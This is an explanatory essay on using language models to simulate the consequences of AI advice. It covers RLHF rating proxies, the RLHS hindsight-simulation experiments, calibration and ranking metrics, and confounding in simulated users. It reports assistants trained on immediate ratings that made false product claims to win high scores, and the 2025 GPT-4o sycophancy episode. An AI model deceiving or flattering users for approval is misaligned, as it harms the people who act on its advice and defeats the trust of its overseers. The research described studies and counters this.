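# How far language models can be trusted to predict the consequences of AI advice

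## What a consequence simulator does and what would make it reliable

A consequence simulator is a language model that predicts what happens after a person receives advice or takes an action. Given a conversation in which someone asks an AI assistant about a mortgage, it describes what the person decides, what the bank does, and how the household's finances stand two years later. Researchers have begun to use such predictions to train assistants, because the human ratings usually used in training are given before the advice has had any consequences. This is only useful if the predictions are reliable, and a simulator can be reliable in one sense but not in another.

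### Ratings at the end of a conversation

The standard way to fit an assistant to people's wishes is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of which answers are better and use them to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Finally, a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

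The proxy is particularly weak for advice because the rater judges the answer at the end of the conversation, while its value depends on what the person does next and how that turns out. The rater therefore has to forecast, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that the answer being rated influences the forecast. An assistant can earn a high rating by making the prospects look better than they are. Liang and colleagues tested this with 200 online participants, who shopped for an item with a required feature when only the chatbot could see whether an item had it. Those whose chatbot was trained on immediate ratings (from a language model standing in for the customer) gave it 3.74 out of 5 before they learned whether the purchase met the requirement, and 2.65 afterwards.

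Something similar has happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and a trial with a small number of users had looked favourable. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI thinks the clicks probably amplified the shift, but the update combined several changes, so the episode doesn't isolate their effect. It matters for advice because, as OpenAI also noted, many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal questions.

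One proposed remedy is to show the rater a simulated outcome before asking for the rating, so that the simulation replaces the rater's own poor forecast.

### Four links from an answer to its worth

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to leave a secure job for a start-up. To evaluate an answer by its likely consequences, a simulator has to get four things right, starting with the person's situation. The message may not mention savings, a child, a visa tied to their current employer, or how many months of cash the start-up has left. The simulator must either fill in these facts or make a prediction that accounts for the different possibilities.

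The simulator next predicts what the person does with the answer, because even a wise answer has no consequences if everyone ignores it. Some people resign the next morning, some ask for unpaid leave, and some show the answer to a spouse and stay in their jobs.

After a person acts on advice, the simulator has to predict how the world responds. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd et al., 2024) separates two kinds of change in simple text games. Turning on a tap has a direct effect (the tap is on), and then the surroundings change by themselves (the cup in the sink fills). GPT-4, a model far behind current ones, correctly predicted at best 77.1% of the direct changes and 49.7% of the changes in the surroundings. A resignation also leads to both kinds of change. Its direct effect is that the person leaves the job and gets a last payslip, but most of the outcome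 depends on whether investors fund the start-up's next round, which is a change in the surroundings.

Last, the simulator or the evaluator has to judge how good the result is for this person. The amount of visible change is a poor guide to this. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from household text games. Opening a cabinet can produce a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating a mug produces only one line of confirmation but may determine whether the task succeeds.

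Written as a formula, the value of an answer is a sum over everything that might be the case and might happen:

V(answer) = Σ P(situation) × P(action | situation, answer) × P(outcome | situation, action) × u(outcome, person)

Here u is the worth of an outcome to the person. The answer appears only once in the formula, in the probability of the action. Liang and colleagues formalise the problem in much the same way, with a world model for how circumstances change, a separate model of human behaviour, and a reward that depends on the person's preferences. They insist that whatever the conversation led the person to believe should affect the predicted outcome only through what the person then does.

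Some invented numbers show how the links interact. Answer A is "stay, unless the start-up can show you two years of cash". Answer B is "go, you will regret not trying". For this person, joining a start-up that lasts two years is worth 1, joining one that folds before then is worth 0, and staying in the current job is worth 0.55. Of the people who receive answer A, 20% find that the start-up has the money and leave, and 80% of the start-ups they join last. Of the people who receive answer B, 50% leave without checking, and 45% of the start-ups they join last.

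- V(A) = 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.60
- V(B) = 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.50

So A is the better advice. An error about how many people leave cannot put B ahead as long as those who hear A still check first, because A is then worth at least 0.55 and B at most 0.55. An error about the world can reverse the ranking. If the simulator predicts a 75% chance of success for the unchecked start-ups instead of 45%, B rises to 0.65 and overtakes A. An error about the person can also reverse it, even if the simulator predicts every event correctly. For someone who finds the secure job dull (0.4) and would not much mind a failed start-up (0.3), A is worth 0.492 and B about 0.508, so a simulator that assigns those preferences to the first person will wrongly rank B above A.

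### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is how close a prediction is to what happens. For yes-or-no events, it is the share of predictions that are correct; for quantities, it can be the average distance from the true value. Accuracy can be slightly misleading for simulated text, because most sentences may be right while the one that matters is wrong. *Beyond State Consistency*, a 2026 paper on text-based simulators, argues roughly that language models can generate plausible developments, but a faithful simulator must also preserve the consequences that bear on action.

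A simulator is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, events to which it gives a 70% chance should occur about 70% of the time. The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and assigning every event a probability of 0.5 always gives a score of 0.25.

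Take ten people who each joined a start-up, four of which survived. A simulator that gave every one of them a 70% chance scores

(4 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.33,

which is worse than a coin. A simulator that gave every one 40% scores 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is exactly (0.7 − 0.4)², the price of the miscalibration.

The 40% simulator is perfectly calibrated on these ten cases, but it would be nearly useless to our job-seeker. It gives a start-up with two years of cash the same chance of survival as one with two months, so it would predict no benefit from checking how much cash a start-up has. A third simulator might give 80% to five of the start-ups, four of which survive, and 0% to the other five, all of which fold. It is also calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.08. The Brier score is more informative than calibration alone because it reflects both calibration and how well a simulator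 tells cases apart.

### Ranking two answers

Training depends more on how answers compare than on their absolute scores. Lambert reports that when raters grade answers on a scale, developers most often record only which answer was chosen and which was rejected, and discard the strength of the preference. Meta kept the margin between the two when training Llama 2 but dropped it for the model's successor after the benefit shrank. With the usual loss function, the reward model then learns only from the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. A constant added to every score also cancels out later, when the algorithm adjusts the assistant, because common methods reward an answer for beating the current average. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a paper on rewards for robots, cites the general result that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding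 a constant does not change the best policy.

What training needs from a simulator, then, is mostly the correct order. A simulator can have large errors and supply it, or small errors and fail to. Take A and B at their true values from above:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Error on each | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.60 | 0.50 | – | A above B |
| First simulator | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | A above B |
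| Second simulator | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.06 | B above A |

The second simulator is more than three times as accurate by any measure, yet an assistant trained on its rankings learns to give the worse advice. An inversion like this occurs when a simulator ranks one answer or policy above another and the true order is the reverse. A simulator ranks A and B correctly as long as it overestimates B relative to A by less than the true gap, which here is 0.10. The first simulator overestimates both equally, so its relative error is zero. The second underestimates A by 0.06 and overestimates B by 0.06, so its relative error is 0.12, which is larger than the gap.

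*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) derives the corresponding identity for reinforcement learning and tests it on 45 control policies for each of two simulated figures, one walking and one running. For the walking figure, the learned model's highest score was 136.5, while the highest true score was 171.0. Its ranking of the policies still agreed well with the true ranking, with a Kendall's τ of 0.800 (1 means identical orders). For the running figure, τ was 0.962. These are preprint results from physics tasks without any language model, so they show that a model can rank options well despite large errors in its scores, but not that it will do so for advice.

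Errors about advice may not cancel so neatly. If a simulator overrates every start-up's chances by ten percentage points, it adds 0.02 to its estimate for answer A, which sends a fifth of people to a start-up, and 0.05 to its estimate for answer B, which sends half. Even a uniform bias therefore favours whichever answer sends more people into situations the simulator is too optimistic about.

Unequal errors also appear in measurements. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two robot policies in simulation and on a real robot, and the simulation identified the better one in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the better policy's success rate was 37.5% in simulation and 40% in reality, while the worse policy's was 73.75% in simulation and 35% in reality. Choosing the worse policy would have lowered the real success rate by only five points. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real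 Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses a measure that accounts for the size of such losses. The measure weights each inversion, a pair of policies ranked in the wrong order, by the real gap between them, then takes the worst case for each policy and averages over all policies.

Even with such weights, a ranking score describes only the pairs it was computed on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies a reward model to the current assistant's answers, which may differ considerably from those in a benchmark. Some misrankings may also do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a simplified kind of policy, a wrong score for an answer the assistant almost never gives has a negligible effect, and that underrating a mediocre answer can even help by keeping training from getting stuck on it.

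Calibration still matters because the value of an answer is calculated from probabilities. Predicting 75% instead of 45% was a calibration error that reversed the order of the answers, and such errors can't always be repaired afterwards. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes WMRL, a method that uses a language model's predictions of experimental results as rewards and rescales them with a monotone (order-preserving) mapping fitted to real runs. Such a mapping can lower 0.80 and 0.70 to 0.60 and 0.50, but it can't correct predictions that are in the wrong order, for example by moving 0.54 above 0.56.

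### Reward models, forecasters and simulated users

A reward model, or a language model prompted to act as a judge, scores an answer directly. A consequence simulator first predicts the events that would follow, and an evaluator then rates them. Gao and colleagues use separate networks for these two jobs in their text games. One predicts the next observation, and the other, the critic, estimates the chance of eventual success. They tested the critic on real next states, so prediction errors could not affect the results. Of 195 pairs of actions with different estimated chances of success, the critic ordered only 57% correctly. But it ordered 11 of 12 pairs correctly when one action had always led to success and the other never had, and choosing actions by its estimates raised the success rate from 56.9% to 70.4%. An evaluator can therefore misjudge actions even when it is given the real next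 states, but one that is unreliable when actions have similar chances of success can still be useful.

An ordinary forecaster estimates whether an event will occur, such as whether a given start-up will exist in two years. The job-seeker's question requires predicting both what will happen if this person hears answer A and what will happen if they hear answer B instead, though we can observe at most one of those outcomes.

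A user simulator plays the person's side of a conversation. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) gives an example in which a user makes one of two requests, the agent acts, and the user's response marks success or failure. That covers how people talk to an assistant, and perhaps a little of what they do with its answers, but not what an employer or an investor does months later. Other models simulate only the surroundings, not a person deciding whether to take advice. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains language models to predict, among other things, the next state of a computer terminal after a series of keystrokes. It distinguishes "Sim RL", in which an agent learns inside such a simulation, from "Real RL", in which it learns on the live system. A consequence simulator for advice has to predict both what the person decides and what happens as a result. In Liang and colleagues' main experiments,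 a single model, Llama-3.1-70B, did both and also rated the outcome.

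## Training an assistant on simulated hindsight

Liang and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). In an early workshop version of the work, they attributed the benefit of hindsight to "simply delaying human feedback", since people judge advice more accurately once they have seen its results. With real advice, the delay could last years, and some participants would suffer the consequences of bad advice. RLHS avoids the wait by simulating the outcome right after the conversation.

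### Foresight value and hindsight value

The theory behind RLHS compares two estimates of what a person stands to gain when a conversation ends. In slightly simplified notation:

Foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

Hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

Both sums run over the possible states of the world, s. The person's state of mind at the end of the conversation, z, includes their beliefs and can also include mood and attention. EU(s, z) is the total reward the person can expect if the world is in state s and they act as z inclines them to, with later rewards counting for less. The two values differ only in the probabilities they use. The first uses b(s | z), the probability the person gives to s after talking to the assistant, and the second uses P(s | w), the simulator's prediction from its own information, w.

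An assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the person more optimistic. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt so that the assistant can't raise the hindsight value in the same way. They infer that errors in the simulator do little harm, because the assistant can't influence them.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. A purchase that meets the requirement is worth 1, one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. A dishonest chatbot says that option A has 8K resolution, and the customer, who is now 95% sure that it does, buys A. The customer expects the purchase to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which is its foresight value. Its hindsight value, calculated by a simulator with access to the specifications, is −1. An honest chatbot leads the customer to buy nothing,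 which is worth 0 by either measure. The lie therefore scores higher than honesty on immediate feedback but lower on hindsight feedback.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how much hindsight is enough. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the unseen remainder can change the difference between two courses of events by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for no hindsight, about 1.1 for 20 steps and 0.05 for 50. An evaluator who chooses between options with some random error, but favours the better one more strongly as the gap grows, will then choose almost as if they had seen everything. The bound covers only the consequences that the evaluator hasn't seen. It has no term for a simulated step that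 turns out to be wrong.

### From conversation to fine-tuning

Liang and colleagues used the following steps to collect their training data from simulated customers, all played by the language model Llama-3.1-70B.

1. The simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two different stores about a product. Liang and colleagues chose this set-up because real users tend to judge a service against others they have used.
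2. The customer decides whether to buy option A, B or C or to buy nothing. The large model first reasons in writing, and the option to which it then gives the highest probability becomes the decision.
3. The simulator supplies an outcome, such as whether the television turned out to have 8K resolution. The comparison condition, immediate feedback, skips this step.
4. The large model, now acting as evaluator, picks the store that gave the better service.
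5. The researchers fine-tune the assistant on these choices.

The researchers gathered 11,000 comparisons for each assistant and kept 1,000 of them for validation. Generating the full dataset took more than two days, and fine-tuning took one to two days.

For the last step they tried two common algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) follows the usual RLHF steps, with a reward model trained on the evaluator's choices and a penalty if the assistant drifts too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the recorded pairs, without a reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

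With either algorithm, the simulated outcomes affect training only through the evaluator's choices. During PPO, the reward model scores each new answer using only the prompt and the answer itself, so nobody simulates the consequences of these new answers.

### The shopping task

The main experiments used ten kinds of product, including televisions, laptops and refrigerators. Each product had a price and eight features. A program wrote the descriptions by choosing a phrase for each feature that said the product had it, said the product lacked it, or left this open, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations per product. The customer saw three options and had one absolute requirement. In some scenarios, only the chatbot knew the prices as well as the features.

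The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. Liang and colleagues measured how well customers fared by what they call true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- −1 if the item lacks the required feature;
- 1 if the item has the feature and the customer has no preference about price;
- the price of the cheapest item with the feature, divided by the price paid, if the customer wants the cheapest suitable item.

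In one scenario, two televisions, priced at $1,475 and $1,807, could play 3D films. A customer who wanted the cheapest suitable set would score 1 for the first and 0.82 for the second.

Liang and colleagues compared partial hindsight, which they describe as limited information about the outcome, closer to what a real customer would learn, with oracle hindsight, which they describe as the full information. The 2025 text doesn't print the prompt for this step, but its examples suggest that the evaluator received information about the item the customer had bought in both cases, and about the other items only with oracle hindsight.

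One failure shows why the items a customer doesn't buy matter. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. An assistant trained on partial hindsight told the customer that only A was suitable. The customer bought A, got adjustable racks, and had no reason to complain, because nothing in the outcome revealed the cheaper machine. The true utility was still 0.81. Training on partial hindsight penalizes an assistant for false claims about the item someone buys, but may not penalize it for failing to mention a better one.

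### Results with simulated customers

Training Llama-2-7B with PPO on immediate feedback raised its ratings but lowered its true utility. By the end of training, most customers gave it the top rating of 5, while true utility averaged −0.71. Utility is negative only when a customer buys a product without a feature they said they needed, so at least 71% of customers must have made such a purchase.

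With partial hindsight, true utility averaged 0.18. Customers no longer usually bought the wrong thing, but the score was still modest, since a chatbot that persuaded everyone to buy nothing would get 0. A perfect assistant would have scored about 0.70 if the program chose its three kinds of phrase equally often, because at least one of the three options would then have had the required feature in about 70% of scenarios. Oracle hindsight reached 0.24, so the extra information made little difference on average.

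Liang and colleagues also replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own model, which is a tenth of the size. True utility was 0.12, so most of the improvement over −0.71 remained, even though an assistant and a simulator built on the same model may share mistakes. This is the closest the experiments come to testing a poor simulator, but how much it shows depends on how hard the simulation task was.

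The effects carried over to questions unrelated to shopping. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model answers questions truthfully, training on immediate feedback lowered the original model's accuracy, while training on partial hindsight raised it. The training used only shopping conversations, so the assistants seem to have learned something more general about honesty.

### The study with 200 people

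Liang and colleagues tested whether the results held for real users in an online study with 200 participants and ten scenarios from the test set. For each scenario, ten people used an assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained on partial hindsight. Both assistants were versions of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned with DPO. Participants could ask about the required feature, ask about the price, or make a decision, and they received answers the assistants had generated in advance.

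Participants rated the service after deciding. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
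| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The problem is hard to detect early because people liked the two assistants about equally before the outcome (first row), so a study that ended there would have found no reason to choose between them. Early ratings of the assistant trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with true utility (p = 0.47), while early ratings of the one trained on simulated hindsight did (p = 0.0005). The assistant trained on immediate feedback also made false claims in eight of the ten scenarios, and the other made none.

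Liang and colleagues report very small p-values for the main comparisons, including 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the second rating, from ordinary t-tests on the participants. But participants in the same scenario read answers from the same prepared set, so the study sampled many people's reactions and rather few examples of each assistant's behaviour. The differences are large enough that this probably doesn't change the direction of the result, though it makes the exact p-values hard to trust.

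The study tests the finished assistant. Buyers learned the true outcome, taken from the product's specifications, rather than a simulated one. The researchers assigned the buyers' requirements, and a bad purchase cost the buyers nothing. The study is good evidence that this assistant gave people more honest information about products. It doesn't measure how often the simulator predicted an outcome correctly, and the 2025 text reports no such figure elsewhere.

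Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer against people in a separate study, in which participants read the same pairs of conversations as the large model. The model's store preference matched the participants' pooled judgement in every case, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time. The agreement is impressive, but the task left little room for disagreement, since a customer who must have a cordless vacuum cleaner and hears that only one of three is cordless has an easy choice.

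### How little the simulator had to predict

A simulator has far less to work out in the shopping task than in the start-up question. The customer's requirement is in the prompt, the customer has four possible actions, and a fixed rule gives the value of each result. The only unknown left is whether a particular product has a particular feature, and that was already recorded in a table when the conversation began.

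It is unclear whether the simulator could see the table. Liang and colleagues describe RLHS in general as lacking privileged information about real outcomes, but their results are hard to explain if that was true in this experiment. Suppose the simulator had to guess, and gave every item a one-in-three chance of having the required feature. Any purchase would then have an expected value of 1/3 − 2/3 = −0.33. A chatbot would score −0.33 whether it truthfully directed a customer to the right television or sent the same customer to the wrong one. Falsely claiming that no suitable television existed would earn a higher score of 0, so training on such guesses would teach an assistant to talk people out of buying things.

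The assistants in the examples learned something better, which was to identify the televisions that had the required feature and recommend the cheapest of them. The simulated outcomes therefore almost certainly drew on the true specifications. If so, the simulator only had to look up a fact, not forecast anything. That would also explain why the assistant's own small model worked nearly as well as the large one, since a small model can read a product list. The result doesn't show that a model of either size can predict whether a start-up will find investors.

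There is also a dispute about what the hindsight corrected. In 2024 Leon Lang and colleagues analysed assistants that learn to deceive because the evaluator can't observe everything relevant. Liang and colleagues argue that the trouble in their own case comes instead from people mispredicting the consequences. They point to the small gap between the results of partial and oracle hindsight, reasoning that if missing information were the main problem, supplying much more of it should have helped a lot more. But partial hindsight already revealed the one hidden fact that decided whether a purchase succeeded. An evaluator who read the specifications before rating the conversation might have caught the same lies without any simulated purchase. The experiments don't include that comparison, so they can't separate the benefit of seeing the consequences from that of seeing the facts.

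### Other settings

Liang and colleagues published a later version of the work in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. It reports results for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses as well as shopping, and adds two more benchmarks, HaluEval and TrustLLM, on which RLHS again did better than the alternatives. An Italian restaurant has eight attributes, such as the freshness of its pasta and its wine list, and a data science course has eight, such as its feedback policy and how long students keep access. As in the shopping setting, the program describes each attribute as present, absent or unspecified. The added settings make it less likely that the result is peculiar to televisions, but the assistant is still reporting entries in a table. The outcome still depends on whether it reported them correctly, and not on whether a student finishes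 the course or finds work afterwards.

Liang and colleagues have proposed harder uses. Someone might ask for code that fits a curve to data, and an evaluator might prefer a version that passes exactly through every point to one that predicts new points better. Hindsight simulation could run both versions on new data before asking for a rating. For mathematical proofs, it could generate unusual cases in which a hidden assumption fails. The coding example is unusually favourable because running the code shows what happens.

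RLHS does not seem to have been independently replicated or extended to open-ended advice about careers, health or money. No AI laboratory is known to have reported using it to train a deployed assistant, but this is only weak evidence that none has, since laboratories don't publish everything about their training. Open-ended advice would be much harder to test. In the shopping experiments, true utility for 1,200 test cases could be computed from the specifications alone, whereas a trial of career advice would have to follow people long enough to learn how their careers turned out.

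## Predicting the effect of an action, not just what usually accompanies it

Recommending a television doesn't change its features, so the simulator in the shopping task could take the outcome from the product table. Advice about health or money is harder to simulate because people usually receive it in response to their existing situation, which also affects the outcome. A simulator that has learned from records of such cases can mistake the effects of a person's situation for effects of the advice.

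### Seeing, doing and imagining

Suppose a record lists people who fell ill, the advice each of them received, and whether they recovered. The advisers could see how ill people were. Of those they told to see a doctor, 80% were severely ill, and of those they told to rest, 20% were. Everyone followed the advice. The (invented) recovery rates are:

| | See a doctor | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 60% | 40% |
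| Mildly ill | 95% | 90% |
| Everyone in the record who got this advice | 67% | 80% |
| Everyone, if half are severely ill and all get this advice | 77.5% | 65% |

Seeing a doctor is better for the severely ill and for the mildly ill, yet the record shows more recoveries after "rest". The reason is the mix of patients behind each figure:

- See a doctor: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%
- Rest: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%

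An assistant trained on a simulator that reproduced this record faithfully would learn to tell people to rest.

Severity is a confounder, a factor that influences both what people do and what happens to them. Such reversals also occur in real medical data. *Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (2026) gives the example of open surgery, which seemed slightly less successful than a closed procedure until Julious and Mullee showed in 1994 that the difference was due to confounding.

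The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question, which *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing questions are about the people who happened to get some advice. Of those told to see a doctor, 67% recovered, written P(recovery | doctor). Doing questions are about what would happen if someone set the advice regardless of how ill people are. If everyone were told to see a doctor, 77.5% would recover, written P(recovery | do(doctor)).

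Imagining concerns a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to a particular person if they had acted differently. Although the table gives the exact effect of each piece of advice, we can't tell from it whether a doctor would have helped a severely ill person who rested and did not recover. Of 100 severely ill people, 60 don't recover with rest. Seeing a doctor would have cured 20 of those 60 if it never prevents a recovery, but all 60 if it cures exactly the people who don't recover with rest.

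A simulator used to choose between two answers before anyone has acted only needs to predict the effects of interventions. Counterfactuals become relevant when the conversation already contains an outcome, for instance when someone mentions that a week of rest hasn't helped.

### Why language models tend to answer the wrong question

A language model learns to continue text, and in most of that text, people receive advice because of their condition. A story in which a nurse says "come in immediately" therefore usually continues with a serious illness. This is a correct prediction about text, but the formula for the value of an answer begins with P(situation), which does not depend on the answer. A simulator that treats the answer as evidence about the person uses P(situation | answer) instead, so it compares the two answers on different people.

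*Better Think Thrice* (2026) traces the difficulty to the training data, which contain what happened after the action someone took but not what would have happened otherwise. More generally, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, as Plečko and colleagues state it, says that observational data cannot determine the effects of interventions without causal assumptions. The two overall rates in the medical record, 67% and 80%, are equally consistent with a world in which doctors help and sicker people see them and one in which everyone is equally ill and doctors do harm.

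A prompt rarely makes clear whether the user is asking about the effect of an action or about what usually accompanies it. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, give the example of a customer who sees a product at a certain price. The user may mean a price the customer happened to find, which probably reflects the shop and the market, or a price set by an experimenter. If the same prompt is used to ask two questions with different correct answers, no model can answer both correctly, however capable it is.

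These errors would systematically bias an assistant's training. Contacting a debt charity would look harmful because the people who do it are in debt, and investing spare savings would look wise partly because the people who do it have savings. Running more simulations would not average out these errors. Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, as Liang and colleagues suggest for RLHS, would not be enough either, because the simulator still needs the information that the person went to a doctor, which is itself evidence of severe illness.

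### Prices that changed the shop

Gui and Toubia found this kind of confounding in simulated shoppers. They had GPT-4o-mini play a customer deciding whether to buy one of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the regular price. They also had the model fill in details the prompt left open. When the product's price was higher, the model supplied higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for the competing brand, and a later expiry date. In a real experiment, changing the product's price would not change any of these details.

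The simulated customers' purchases also looked wrong. Their demand first rose with the price and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia excluded the price of zero. When about 1,000 people in the United States answered the same questions, fewer of them wanted a product as its price rose.

One possible fix is to state the missing details in the prompt, but a simulated customer may then pay too much attention to them. When the prompt included a competitor's price for Coca-Cola, simulated customers bought the Coke whenever its price was no higher than the competitor's, and never otherwise. Real shoppers pay less attention to competing prices. Describing the customer in more detail had mixed results. With 14 demographic traits, the average gap between simulated and real purchase probabilities was 0.225. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money cut the gap to 0.097, but it rose back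 to 0.193 with a 30-trait description.

### User drift

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, gives a formal account of this problem for simulated people and calls it user drift. In its example, a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may continue as though the man were a serious athlete. If the coach speaks more generally, the model may play him as less active. Two different simulated people would then be rating the coaches, even though the prompt described the same man each time.

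In their notation, L stands for the traits given in the prompt, X for all the person's traits, A for the treatment (here, the coach) and Y for the response. The average response to treatment a is then:

- in a real experiment, Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | L)
- in a simulation, Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | A = a, L)

The sums run over all the people who would fit the description L, and the expressions differ only in the last factor. A real person has their traits before the treatment begins, whereas a language model fills in the unstated traits after the treatment has appeared in its prompt. The treatment can therefore change traits that should already have been fixed.

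Lin and colleagues show that the measured effect equals the true effect plus a selection bias. When half the people get each treatment, this bias is the average of two comparisons, each of which keeps the treatment the same and changes only the people. The doctor example, in percentage points, gives:

- measured effect: 67 − 80 = −13
- both groups of patients see a doctor: 67 − 88 = −21
- both groups of patients rest: 50 − 80 = −30
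- selection bias: (−21 − 30) / 2 = −25.5
- true effect: −13 + 25.5 = 12.5

The result matches the difference between 77.5% and 65%. Selection bias can also make a useless treatment look good, or a good one look better than it is.

### Testing for drift with negative controls

Nobody can calculate the bias this way for a real simulator, because the traits it has assumed are mostly hidden. Lin and colleagues instead use a test from epidemiology that checks a negative control outcome, which is something the treatment cannot affect but the hidden traits can. The test relies on the definition of an intervention. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) states formally that changing an action leaves a variable as it was unless some causal path leads from the action to that variable. The simulated patients could be asked what their temperature was the day before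 they sought advice. If the ones told to see a doctor report a higher fever, the advice has changed the traits the simulator assumed for them.

Lin and colleagues measure the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. In the medical record, the distance between the two groups' severity distributions is 0.6 (80% against 20%).

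The researchers tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba in three settings. In an opinion survey, each simulated person had a given age and sex and read a statement for or against making border security a top concern. The main question was whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high priority. In separate branches of the conversation, the researchers asked control questions on topics including race, citizenship, party and views on other policies. In the other two settings, a chatbot praised or criticized a book or a film over several turns, and the simulated person then said how likely they were to read or watch it. The controls there included race and whether the person had already heard of the title.

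Control answers differed substantially between the two conditions in all three settings. In the survey, most models drifted by similar amounts, but Gemma-3-4B drifted much more. The amounts varied widely for books and films, and GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B hardly drifted when discussing films. Lin and colleagues suggest that models drift because they are good at inferring context, and that these two are the worst at it. The two models were also the worst at recalling their own stated traits after a conversation about books. If this explanation is right, better models may drift more. But it fits the survey poorly, because Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, drifted most there.

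The measurements have two weaknesses. First, some of the controls are doubtful, since a statement about national security might well change what a real person says about terrorism, one of the policies in the control questions. Race and citizenship are safer controls. Second, chance alone makes the distance greater than zero, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Most models gave 30 answers per simulated person and condition, which for a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly gives an expected distance of about 0.10 even without drift. Gemini 3 Flash, the only closed model, gave five answers, which raises the expected distance to about 0.25.

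### Settling who the person is

Lin and colleagues tried to remedy this by stating more of the person's traits. To treat both conditions equally, they asked the simulated people in each about further traits after every round, picked one set of answers at random from the pooled results, and added it to the person's description in both. They began with general traits such as region, income and education. Later rounds added answers to 20 questions related to the topic, such as whether the person works in an industry that often employs immigrants.

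In the survey, drift fell overall, but for several models the general traits increased it before the topical questions reduced it. For books and films, drift fell clearly for many models and stayed flat for others, mainly GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated treatment effects also changed in the early rounds, then levelled off, which suggests that drift had distorted them.

An estimate that has levelled off can still be wrong, and Lin and colleagues did not run the same experiments on people. Writing a trait into a prompt is less reliable than selecting real people who have that trait, and each added trait may narrow the range of people the model simulates. Part of the measured fall in distance may also be an artefact, because a simulated person described in more detail tends to give more uniform answers, which produce a smaller distance by chance.

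Pooling the two conditions equally can also misrepresent the population. It would make half the simulated patients severely ill, which happens to be right for the population in the example. If advisers had told only one person in ten to see a doctor, and the share of severely ill patients in each group stayed the same, 26% of all patients would be severely ill, but the pooled answers would still make it half. Both pieces of advice would be compared on the same patients, as they should be, but too many of those patients would be severely ill.

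Gui and Toubia recommend a simpler measure, telling the model that the experimenter chose the price at random and from what range. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's average error from 0.532 to 0.397 without any training. Across the GPT models they tried, the improvement ranged from 1% to over 60%. It also reduced the error from 0.134 to 0.113 for a version of GPT-4o-mini that they had fine-tuned on the survey of real shoppers. The benefit was larger when the training data also included 10,000 irrelevant records of Amazon purchases. The error then fell from 0.233 with no mention of random prices in training or testing to 0.120 with the explanation in both.

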